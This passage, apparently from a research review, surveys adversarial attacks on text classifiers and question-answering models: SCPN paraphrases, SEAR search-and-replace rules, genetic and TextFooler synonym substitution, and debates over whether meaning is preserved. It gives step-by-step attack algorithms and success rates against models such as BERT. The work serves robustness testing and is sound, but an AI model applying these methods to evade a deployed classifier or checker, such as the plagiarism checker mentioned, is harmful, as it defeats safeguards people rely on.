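5. A filter discards outputs that look like nonsense. An output must score at least 0.5 on n-gram overlap, a measure of the short word sequences it shares with the input, and at least 0.7 on a similarity score from a model trained on ParaNMT-50M.

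The network in step 4 is an LSTM that produces its output piece by piece. Its state at step t is

hₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; aₜ; zₜ]).

Here wₜ₋₁ represents the previous word, aₜ is a weighted average of the network's representation of the input sentence, and zₜ is a weighted average of its representation of the target tree. The weights change at every step, so the network can use the part of the tree it is about to fill. It can also copy words from the input.

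In the lecture slides *Paraphrase generation*, Iyyer (2020) gives an example that applies the template S → NP , PP , VP to the sentence "The man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall." The template specifies a noun phrase, then a prepositional phrase (PP) between commas, then a verb phrase. The parse generator adds the lower levels, such as a determiner and a noun inside the first phrase. The second network then produces "The man, at the base of the waterfall, is standing in the water."

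The paraphrase has the same meaning as the original and nearly all the same words. An entailment classifier had to decide whether each sentence implies that "A man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall". It correctly predicted "entailment" for the original but wrongly predicted "neutral" for the paraphrase.

### How good the paraphrases were

Iyyer and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each of 100 paraphrases per system, using only paraphrases whose template differed from that of the source sentence. With templates as input, 62.3% of SCPN's ratings were "grammatical paraphrase", 19.3% were "ungrammatical paraphrase" and 18.3% were "no paraphrase". For plain back-translation through Czech, the shares were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Controlling the structure therefore reduced quality little, if at all, in this test.

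Goyal and Durrett (2020) got worse results when they tested SCPN independently in *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*. They used ten fixed templates per sentence, and their filter rejected 40.6% of the outputs. Raters judged 39.3% of the remaining outputs not to be paraphrases, about twice the share in the first study. Goyal and Durrett had dropped sentences of fewer than eight tokens, which probably made the task harder. The first study also seems to have taken its target structures from real paraphrases of the same sentences, so the templates would have suited them. Templates from a fixed list may not suit a sentence, and Iyyer and colleagues used such a list in their attack.

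When a template doesn't suit the sentence, SCPN fills the required slots with whatever words it can. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a question template, it produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A template that puts the subordinate clause first worked much better on the same sentence, producing "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief."

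To measure control, the team parsed the outputs and counted how many had exactly the requested template. SCPN's outputs matched 64.5% of the time when it received the true tree of a reference paraphrase, and 51.6% of the time when the parse generator supplied the tree. The generator's trees had the right template 99.9% of the time, but they could omit or reorder phrases lower in the tree. Exact matching is also strict, because an output fails if a single phrase is out of place. Back-translation, which can't target a structure, matched the reference template 11.1% of the time and kept the input's template 28.7% of the time.

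A matching template still leaves much of the sentence's structure open. In *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019) counted the changes needed to turn the output's parse tree into that of a reference sentence. On average, an unaltered input was 12.0 changes away, while SCPN's output was 9.9 away with a template and 5.9 away with a full tree.

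### Breaking two classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The other predicted entailment on SICK, a collection of short, simple sentence pairs. For SICK, they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair. For every input, they gave SCPN ten templates drawn at random from its list of twenty, and they took the ten most probable back-translations from the comparison system.

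An input counted as broken if the classifier labeled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. The team then took 100 adversarial examples from each system and had three workers label each one from scratch. The validity rate is the share of these judgments that matched the original label.

| | Sentiment (SST) | Entailment (SICK) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs broken by SCPN | 41.8% | 33.8% |
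| Inputs broken by back-translation | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| Validity rate, SCPN | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Validity rate, back-translation | 68.1% | 81.0% |

The shares of broken inputs are percentages of all inputs, including those the classifier got wrong from the start. The sentiment classifier had 83.1% accuracy on ordinary test data. If it did about as well on the attacked inputs, SCPN broke roughly half of those the classifier had first labeled correctly.

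SCPN broke about twice as many sentiment inputs as back-translation and two thirds more entailment inputs. Some of this advantage may come from variety alone. Back-translations of a sentence mostly differ from it by a word or two, so ten of them give the classifier fewer distinct chances to fail than ten paraphrases with different structures. Iyyer and colleagues tried a different search method to make the back-translations more varied, but workers then rated 49% of them as not paraphrases.

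The differences in validity are less certain, because with 100 examples per system, each rate has a sampling error of about four percentage points. The 3.3-point gap on entailment could easily be due to chance, and even the 9-point gap on sentiment is not conclusive.

### Why the two figures cannot be multiplied

Multiplying 41.8% by 77.1% does not give the share of sentiment inputs that SCPN broke with a valid paraphrase, because the first figure is a percentage of inputs and the second is a percentage of paraphrases. One input can have several paraphrases that mislead the classifier, and only one of them has to be valid for the input to count as broken.

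Suppose SCPN breaks 40 of 100 inputs with 100 misleading paraphrases, of which 77 are valid. If each of the 40 inputs has at least one valid misleading paraphrase, all 40 are genuinely broken. But if 10 inputs have seven valid misleading paraphrases each, and the other 30 have one misleading paraphrase each, of which only 7 are valid, then only 17 inputs are genuinely broken. Multiplying 40 by 77% gives about 31 in both cases. To get the right number, the workers would have had to judge every misleading paraphrase of each input they looked at.

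The validity rate also depends on how often workers agree with the dataset's labels for unaltered sentences, which the study doesn't report. Some sentences from film reviews are hard to classify even in their original wording, so part of the missing 23% may be ordinary disagreement. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a later test collection, drops doubtful cases by including SCPN outputs only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and it matched the original one.

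A paraphrase can lose part of the original meaning even when the label is still valid, a distinction that became important in later audits of synonym attacks. One review calls a film "moody, heartbreaking", praises its natural style and finds the characters entirely believable even where the script isn't. Using a template with slots for an adverb, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, SCPN produced a sentence that begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style" and goes on to call "his characters" convincing. The paraphrase drops the first two adjectives and adds a man who wasn't in the original. A reader might still call the sentence favorable, but it contains less praise than before, which makes the classifier's switch to "negative" easier to excuse.

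Whole clauses can be lost in the same way. In one sentence, the speaker asks for water, mentions having dry lips and promises to try to tell the listener something. A two-clause template reduced this to "give me some water, my lips are dry", dropping the promise. If the missing part contains a negation or the reviewer's verdict, the correct label may change. In other cases, the classifier is clearly wrong. The sentiment classifier correctly labeled "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but mislabeled the paraphrase "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

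The 41.8% is also a worst-case figure, because an input counts as broken if the classifier fails on any one of up to ten paraphrases. The risk of failure on a single paraphrase would be lower.

Both targets were small bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in each direction, and both had modest training sets. Higher accuracy evidently gave little protection in a later test. In *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, Huang and Chang (2021) used SCPN against a sentiment classifier with 91.9% accuracy on a version of the same film-review data. With only five paraphrases per sentence, the attack succeeded on 46.7% of the examples. Some of these successes must be paraphrases that changed the correct label, but Huang and Chang report no validity rate for the attack.

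### Later controlled paraphrasers

Much of the later work tried to avoid forcing sentences into structures that don't suit them. Goyal and Durrett replaced the fixed list of templates with a system that proposes new orders for the phrases in each input, then writes a paraphrase that roughly follows one of them. For "if it continues to rain I will carry an umbrella", it can propose putting the condition last. The filter rejected 15.9% of its outputs, compared with 40.6% of SCPN's, but raters judged that 32.9% of those that passed were not paraphrases.

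Huang and Chang's network, SynPG, can train on any collection of text and doesn't need paraphrase pairs. It learns to rebuild a sentence from its tree and an unordered list of its words. It did not improve control over sentence structure. Given full trees on ParaNMT-50M, SynPG matched the requested template 71.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for SCPN. SCPN scored 64.5% in its original study, which used a different sample.

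AESOP (2021) starts from a pretrained model and writes out the target parse tree before the paraphrase. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) compares AESOP with ChatGPT, which received five worked examples in its prompt. AESOP has only 140 million parameters, but it did better on every measure of meaning and structure. ChatGPT was better at imitating the structure of an example sentence than at following a written parse tree.

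GPT-4 had similar trouble with a simpler task, writing any sentence that fits a given tree. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) found that it matched the tree exactly in 17.6% of cases without examples and 19.5% with five. It often added an adjective or adverb that the tree had no place for. To improve the match, they had a smaller model write several candidate sentences in parallel, scored the unfinished text with a parser, and kept extending the candidates that fitted best. This method raised the F1 score for matching the tree's phrases from 12 to about 93 for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

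## 2018: Search-and-replace rules that change a model's answers

An attack with SCPN gives a developer a long list of individual failures but doesn't show what they have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues, working at the same time as Iyyer's team, looked for general changes in wording that a model can't handle. Their method first finds paraphrases that change a model's prediction, the "semantically equivalent adversaries" (SEAs) defined earlier. It then condenses them into semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), which are search-and-replace instructions, such as "change 'movie' to 'film'", that cause errors on many inputs. Both stages need only the model's outputs, so a tester can use them without knowing the model's inner workings.

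### Scoring a paraphrase

The paraphrases come from a refined form of back-translation. Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, had pointed out a weakness of going through a single foreign sentence. The system that translates back into English never sees the original, so anything the foreign sentence fails to express is lost. Their remedy was to produce many foreign translations F₁, F₂, … of a sentence x and to use all of them at once. The probability that the next English word is w becomes

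P(w) = Σ P(Fᵢ | x) · P(w | Fᵢ),

where the second factor also depends on the English words written so far. With several languages, the system averages their results at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives P(x′ | x), the probability of the whole paraphrase x′. A translation system also learns which English sentences are likely, so clumsy paraphrases tend to get low probabilities.

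These probabilities are not comparable from one sentence to the next. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they have to share the total probability of 1, and each gets a small part. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided by the probability that the system gives to the original sentence itself:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

The slides for a talk by Ribeiro and colleagues include a worked example.

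| Original | Paraphrase | Probability | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| | Great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Changing "good" to "great" has a probability of 0.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. A probability cutoff of 0.15 would therefore reject the change in the first case and accept it in the second, even though its score is 0.29 in both.

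To decide how high a score counts as "same meaning", the team asked crowdworkers to judge a set of candidates and found the threshold that best separated those the workers considered equivalent from the rest. The resulting threshold of 0.0008 is very permissive, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass.

The underlying probabilities are only a moderate guide to meaning. Mallinson and colleagues compared their probabilities with human ratings of 26,455 pairs of words and phrases, and the best rank correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. To get that result, they used German and Czech, and far more training data than Ribeiro and colleagues had.

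To find an SEA, the program tries paraphrases until the model's prediction changes or the score drops below the threshold. In one test, a visual question-answering model answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" Ribeiro and colleagues considered the first two paraphrases equivalent to the original and the third close enough to be useful. The fourth is ungrammatical and of little use to a developer.

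### From "What color" to "Which color"

Suppose the model changes its answer when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" The smallest rule that describes this change is What → Which, but that rule also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

The program therefore proposes longer versions that include the neighboring words, such as What color → Which color. That rule is safe but applies only to questions about color. To get rules of intermediate breadth, the program replaces some words with part-of-speech tags. For example, What NOUN → Which NOUN also covers "What kind of floor is it?"

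Next, the program drops every rule for which fewer than 90% of the rewrites count as equivalent, which removes the rule What → Which. The program judges equivalence by the score S and its threshold, and no person has checked any rule yet.

Thousands of candidates may remain, and a developer has time for only a few. The program looks for a set R of at most B rules that maximizes

Σ max S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)),

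where r(x) is the input x after rule r, SEA equals 1 if the rewrite is an adversary and 0 if not, the maximum is over the rules in R, and the sum is over all the inputs. Each input counts once, however many of the chosen rules change its prediction. What color → Which color is therefore worthless once What NOUN → Which NOUN is in the set, because the broader rule already covers all its failures.

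Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so the program builds one greedily, adding at each step the rule that raises the total most. Suppose rule A changes the answers to questions 1 to 10, rule B to questions 1 to 9, and rule C to questions 11 and 12, all with a score of 1. The program picks A and then C. B alone causes more errors than C, but A already causes all of them. For sums of this form, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

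In the last step, a person reads the selected rules and rejects any that change the meaning. When the person rejects a rule, the program recomputes the rest of the list.

### Doubled question marks and British spelling

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on BiDAF, on a visual question-answering model and on the fastText sentiment model. The flip rates below are shares of the predictions that were correct before the rewrite.

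| Model | Rule | A changed prediction | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | ? → ?? | Length of the Rhine: "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| BiDAF | What VERB → So what VERB | Name of Gandhi's work: "Satyagraha" to "Civil Disobedience" | 2% |
| BiDAF | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Tesla's health problem: "nervous breakdown" to "relations" | 1% |
| Visual | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Kind of floor: "wood" to "marble" | 3.9% |
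| Visual | Who is → Who's, What has → What's | Person holding the baby: "woman" to "man" | 3.3% |
| Visual | color → colour | Color of the tray: "pink" to "green" | 2.2% |
| Visual | Where is → Where's, How is → How's | State of the desk: "messy" to "empty" | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | is → was | "Ray Charles is legendary": positive to negative | 4% |
| Sentiment | movie → film | "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked": negative to positive | 2% |
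| Sentiment | film → movie | "Excellent film": positive to negative | 1% |

The new answer about the Rhine is the population of Cologne, which the passage also mentions. The four visual rules together flip more than 10% of the model's correct answers.

Some of the rules suggest why the models' answers change. The visual model's training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", so it had never seen one that began with "which". The problem with "colour" probably comes from American data. In the sentiment examples, "film" pushes the prediction toward positive even next to "sucked", and "movie" pushes it toward negative even next to "excellent". Since fastText relies on single words and word pairs, a word that was more common in favorable training reviews could have this effect.

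A rule with a low flip rate can still change many answers where it applies. Nie (2019), in *Reading Group Blog*, reports an objection from a Stanford reading group that the rate is a share of all correct predictions, including those for inputs that the rule leaves unchanged. If only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", the British spelling might change the answer to every one of them. The doubled question mark fits nearly every question, so its 3% is close to the risk per use. The published rate suits a developer who wants to know how much damage a rule does across a dataset, but someone who always writes "colour" would care more about the rate among the questions that the rule changes.

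### Crowdworkers and experts against the program

In their first user study, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could find SEAs as often as the program. They took 100 inputs that the model had answered correctly for each of two tasks, visual question answering and sentiment. Three crowdworkers saw each input and had ten attempts to change the prediction by rewording it, with immediate feedback. They then picked their successful rewording closest in meaning to the original. The program submitted its highest-scoring SEA. In a third condition, workers chose the best of the program's top five.

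At least ten other workers rated each result from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and results with a median rating of 4 or more counted as equivalent. Each figure is the share of a task's 300 comparisons in which the method produced an equivalent adversary.

| | Visual questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 34% | 25% |
| Program alone | 36% | 26% |
| Workers choosing from the program's top five | 45% | 33% |

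The program alone did no better than the workers, since a gap of one or two points means little in a sample this small. The combination did clearly better because the score often ranked a bad paraphrase first, and people easily spotted a good one further down the list.

Workers and the program also found different failures. In about a third of the comparisons between workers and the program alone, only one of the two succeeded. No worker thought of changing "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?", which changed the visual model's answer. The workers could use the picture, for example to expand "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?"

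In the second study, 26 students, graduates and professors wrote search-and-replace rules. All had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or NLP. They tried to cause as many errors as possible with up to ten rules that preserved the meaning of the text, using an interface that showed how many errors each rule caused and where it applied. Afterward they vetted 20 SEARs per task, and only the first ten they accepted were counted.

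| | Visual questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent vetting SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The accepted SEARs flipped more than three times as many predictions as the experts' own rules, and the experts spent less time reviewing them than writing their own. Writing a good rule is hard because an expert has to preserve the meaning of the text and also guess where the model is likely to fail. Part-of-speech tags, which make a rule apply more broadly, were another obstacle. Only half of the experts tried them for visual questions, and only 36% tried them for sentiment.

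The instructions suggested about 15 minutes per task, so the study doesn't show what an expert could find in a day. The times also leave out the computing needed to generate the rules. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) needed more than two months to generate rules from 9,999 examples for a fact-checking model, and about a day for a sample of 1,000. The number of queries to the model grows with the square of the number of examples.

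### Rules that nobody has vetted

All 40 rules had passed the automatic 90% filter, but the experts accepted an average of only 8.69 of the 20 visual rules, compared with 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules. By the experts' standards, more than half the rules in an unvetted visual set would change the meaning too often to be useful, which would inflate the set's flip rate.

One rejected rule replaces "on" with "in", turning "What is on?" into "What is in?" Another deletes "on" after a verb, turning "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?" Ribeiro and colleagues found that the score penalizes preposition changes too little and favors common words.

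The selection step probably makes this worse. It favors rules that change many predictions, and a rule that alters the meaning will do so even in a good model. If the score mistakenly rates such a rule as equivalent, the rule has an advantage over rules that do preserve meaning.

Experts also disagreed with each other. At least 20 of the 26 accepted each of 16 sentiment rules, but only four visual rules reached that level. These counts somewhat understate the experts' agreement because each rejection changed the list, so they did not all see the same rules. The four visual rules are those in the table above, and they flip more than 10% of correct answers by themselves, so lenient judges cannot account for most of the 14.2%.

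Replacement rules are easier to accept in sentiment analysis because the meaning of a film review can change in many ways without changing its opinion of the film. "Ray Charles was legendary" and "Ray Charles is legendary" differ in meaning, but both are praise. With a factual claim, changing the tense can change whether the claim is true.

Thorne and colleagues tested SEARs on this kind of text. Their systems had to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a short claim, or has too little information. They tried three sets of rules and do not report vetting any of them for the task. They annotated about 100 rewritten claims from each set, checking the grammar and whether the label was still right. The share of correct claims was 62.5% for rules generated on the full set of examples, 55.0% for rules from the smaller sample, and 50.0% for rules that Ribeiro and colleagues had found for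 sentiment analysis. It was 97.0% for unmodified claims. The rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted words such as "only", which can turn a true claim into a false one.

To compare attacks, Thorne and colleagues multiplied the average share of the score that systems lost by the share of claims that were correct, and called the product "potency". For the rules from the full set, potency was 57.8% × 62.5%, or about 36%, compared with 43% for unmodified claims. The rules' potency was low mainly because so many rewrites were wrong, so it doesn't show that the rules made claims easier. Systems may well have failed more often on the correct rewrites than on ordinary claims, but checking this would require scoring them on the correct rewrites alone.

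When Thorne and colleagues used the same ratio to rank paraphrases from a different generator, they found that it gave extremely high values to some nonsense full of repeated words. They therefore discarded the top quarter of the ranking as well as the bottom quarter.

Developers can reuse a vetted rule by applying it to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the change. Ribeiro later made invariance tests part of CheckList, a 2020 method for testing how models behave.

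### Rewordings out of reach

A SEAR replaces one unbroken stretch of text, so it cannot, for example, move the last phrase to the front. The paraphrases behind the rules are also close to the originals. In the first user study, the program's SEAs differed from the original by an average of 6.2 characters for visual questions and 9.0 for sentiment, compared with 18.1 and 43.3 for the workers' rewordings. One worker changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point", which reverses the order and replaces the word of praise. No search-and-replace rule would make that change in other reviews.

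*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) similarly concludes that automatic paraphrases in general are not enough on their own to evaluate a model. In that study, people who wrote paraphrases varied the meaning and conversational implications of the problems more than programs did.

The method was also limited to single sentences, because translation-based paraphrasing was inaccurate on long texts. The sentiment study used sentence-sized reviews. The SQuAD rules changed only the questions, so they could not reveal errors caused by rewording the passages.

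*OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) later tested the rules and SCPN against the same BERT sentiment classifier, using 1,000 sentences that it had labeled correctly. The rules changed 12% of the predictions and SCPN changed 68%. However, the rules' rewrites averaged 0.90 on an automatic scale of similarity to the original, compared with 0.56 for SCPN's, and the rules introduced fewer grammatical errors than any of the other 14 attacks tested. Zeng and colleagues did not have people check the labels, so some of the predictions may have changed under SCPN because the rewrite had changed the sentence's sentiment.

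## 2018 to 2020: Synonym substitution and the dispute over preserved meaning

Ribeiro and colleagues generated their rules with back-translation, which was too inaccurate for long texts. Other researchers avoided the problem by swapping single words for synonyms. This method needs only a list of similar words, leaves the rest of the text alone, and makes the possible rewrites easy to search. A review with 20 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has 9²⁰ versions, about 12 quintillion, but a program can change one word at a time and keep the changes that lower the model's probability for the right answer. The program can also limit changes in meaning by capping the number of swaps or rejecting substitutes whose meaning is too far from the original word's.

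By 2019, synonym substitution attacks seemed able to make BERT misclassify almost any text. In 2020, human judges compared the altered texts with the originals and, on average, did not agree that the meaning had been preserved.

### Breeding a misleading review

Attacks on image models usually follow the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The algorithm needs only the probability the model assigns to each label.

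The team chose substitutes using word vectors. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their ordinary vectors can be close together. To address this, the team used "counter-fitted" vectors, which an earlier project had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

1. Pick a word at random, favoring words with many close neighbors and skipping common articles and prepositions.
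2. Find its eight nearest neighbors and drop any beyond a fixed distance.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The program applies this step to the original review 60 times, producing 60 altered versions. If none of them misleads the classifier, it keeps the best one and replaces the rest. To make each replacement, it picks two versions as parents at random, favoring those closer to misleading the classifier. It then builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the basic step to the child. It stops after 20 generations if no version has succeeded.

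The sentiment target was an LSTM with 90% accuracy on IMDB film reviews. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the basic step without breeding succeeded on only 52%. On entailment, the attack could change only the hypothesis, which averages nine words, and it succeeded on 70% of 500 items. In one case, changing "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis turned a correct "entailment" into "contradiction".

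Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label, compared with about 77% for SCPN's paraphrases. The volunteers also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which is close to the middle of the scale, though the team called the difference small.

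### TextFooler's greedy search

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a faster attack that changes the most influential words first. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w),

where F is the model's score for Y. If deleting w changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the resulting rise in the new label's score.

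TextFooler starts with the most important word, collects up to 50 of its neighbors from the same counter-fitted vectors, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the text and rejects those that change the passage too much. To measure the change, it uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a passage into a single vector, and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If any remaining substitute changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the passage's vector closest to the original's and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

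The figures below are accuracies on 1,000 texts per collection, including those the model got wrong from the start.

| Texts | LSTM before | LSTM after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 80.7% | 3.1% | 86.0% | 11.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 89.8% | 0.3% | 90.9% | 13.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.0% | 2.1% | 97.0% | 6.6% |
| News, sorted by topic | 91.3% | 3.8% | 94.2% | 12.5% |
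| News, real or fake | 94.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% | 19.3% |

The drop for BERT in the first row means that the attack succeeded on 86.6% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly. On the entailment dataset SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%, although TextFooler changed only one or two words in hypotheses that average eight.

Much of the drop in accuracy came from TextFooler's choice of which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the film-review sentences correctly. The failures were also fairly specific to the model under attack. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to mislead the LSTM.

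In the team's own human checks, judges' labels for altered and original texts agreed 92% of the time on film-review sentences and 85% on SNLI. Their similarity ratings averaged 0.91 and 0.86, on a scale where 1 means "similar", 0.5 "ambiguous" and 0 "dissimilar". The team also reported some bad swaps, such as "testify the ransom money" in a sentence about one man showing the money to another.

### Four constraints

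Morris and colleagues argued that the field had no agreed definition of a successful attack, so nobody could tell which attacks were better. They proposed four kinds of constraint and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the change must not add errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
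- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters. Heavy misspelling, as in "5umm3r's", breaks this one.
- Non-suspicion: the text must not look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect that Shakespeare did not write it.

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A student who wants to get a plagiarized essay past a checker needs good grammar. Someone who shares a pirated book can leave visible edits, because its readers know it is pirated and don't mind.

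Synonym attacks are supposed to meet all four requirements. To test this, the team had ten crowdworkers judge each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the team's proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

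Some examples are plainly unfair tests of the classifier. TextFooler rewrote praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" as "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It also changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns a criticism into something close to a compliment.

The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people rarely make, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Workers who were shown a mixture of original and altered film-review sentences judged whether a computer had changed each one, and they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

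### Similar, or the same in meaning?

Both earlier teams had asked people how similar the texts were, a question for which Amazon's crowdsourcing site offered a ready-made form. Morris and colleagues thought this made the attacks look better at preserving meaning than they were, because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. They instead asked directly about meaning and highlighted the characters that had changed.

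How the texts are shown to human judges may affect their answers as much as the question they are asked. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people shown two long documents that differ by a few words won't bother with the details. Workers in that study saw only a short stretch of text around each swap, with the changed word highlighted.

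It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the wording of the question. TextFooler's score of 0.91 came from volunteers with a university background, who used a three-point scale to judge examples made to fool an LSTM. The score of 3.28 came from crowdworkers who judged examples made to fool BERT. Morris and colleagues report no test in which the same people answered both questions about the same texts.

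### The same attack with stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then adjusted TextFooler's limits to match human judgment. Based on workers' ratings of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute. They then used that limit to generate examples at five levels of sentence similarity, and workers agreed on average that the examples at 0.98 preserved the meaning. The new attack, TFAdjusted, applied both limits and rejected any swap that LanguageTool flagged as adding an error.

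| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI, a more varied entailment collection | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

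The success rate of attacks on BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, mostly because of the word-similarity limit. On film-review sentences, removing only that limit raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence-similarity limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it by one percentage point.

These results changed the comparison between the two attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success than the genetic attack, 99.7% against 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% against 70.0% on SNLI, which suggested that TextFooler had a better search. But its limits were looser. The genetic attack limits the distance between word vectors rather than their cosine similarity, but for vectors u and v of length 1 the two are equivalent, since

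‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. Morris and colleagues put the genetic attack's minimum cosine at 0.75 and TextFooler's at 0.5. (The TextFooler paper gives 0.7, but Hauser and colleagues also found 0.5.) On SNLI the genetic attack also had the harder goal of turning "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while TextFooler could settle for any wrong label.

When both searches attacked BERT under the same limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often. On film-review sentences, its success rate was 95.0% under TextFooler's limits, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler, and 12.0% under the strict limits, compared with 10.6%. TextFooler was faster, averaging 77 queries to the model under its own limits, while the genetic search averaged 3,226.

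Hauser and colleagues later found another loose limit in TextFooler. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps that each pass the check. When they corrected this without changing the thresholds, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

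### Meaning lost in the input and in the output

A machine translation system has no single correct label, so a changed output is not automatically an error. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack on such a system should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. To measure this, let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let t be the similarity between the system's translation of the original and a human reference translation, and t′ the same for the altered sentence. The relative loss in the output is

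d = (t − t′) / t,

or 0 if the translation didn't get worse. An attack succeeds if s + d > 1, which is the same as d > 1 − s. In words, the output must lose more than the input did.

One successful attack swapped letters or added a letter in each of three words in a French sentence about filing more lawsuits, which reduced the English translation to "de plus." Here s was 0.81 and d was 0.84, totaling 1.65.

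The team compared three kinds of attack, each of which changed up to three words. These are the average results for one of its systems, an LSTM that translates French into English.

| Permitted change | Input similarity (s) | Output loss (d) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Misspelling | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

Replacing a word with a nearby one damaged the source sentence more than it damaged the translation in all twelve combinations of language, network type and vocabulary that the team tried. However, the nearest words were often not synonyms, because the team used the translation system's own word vectors without counter-fitting. For example, one swap replaced the French word for "why" with the word for "interrogate".

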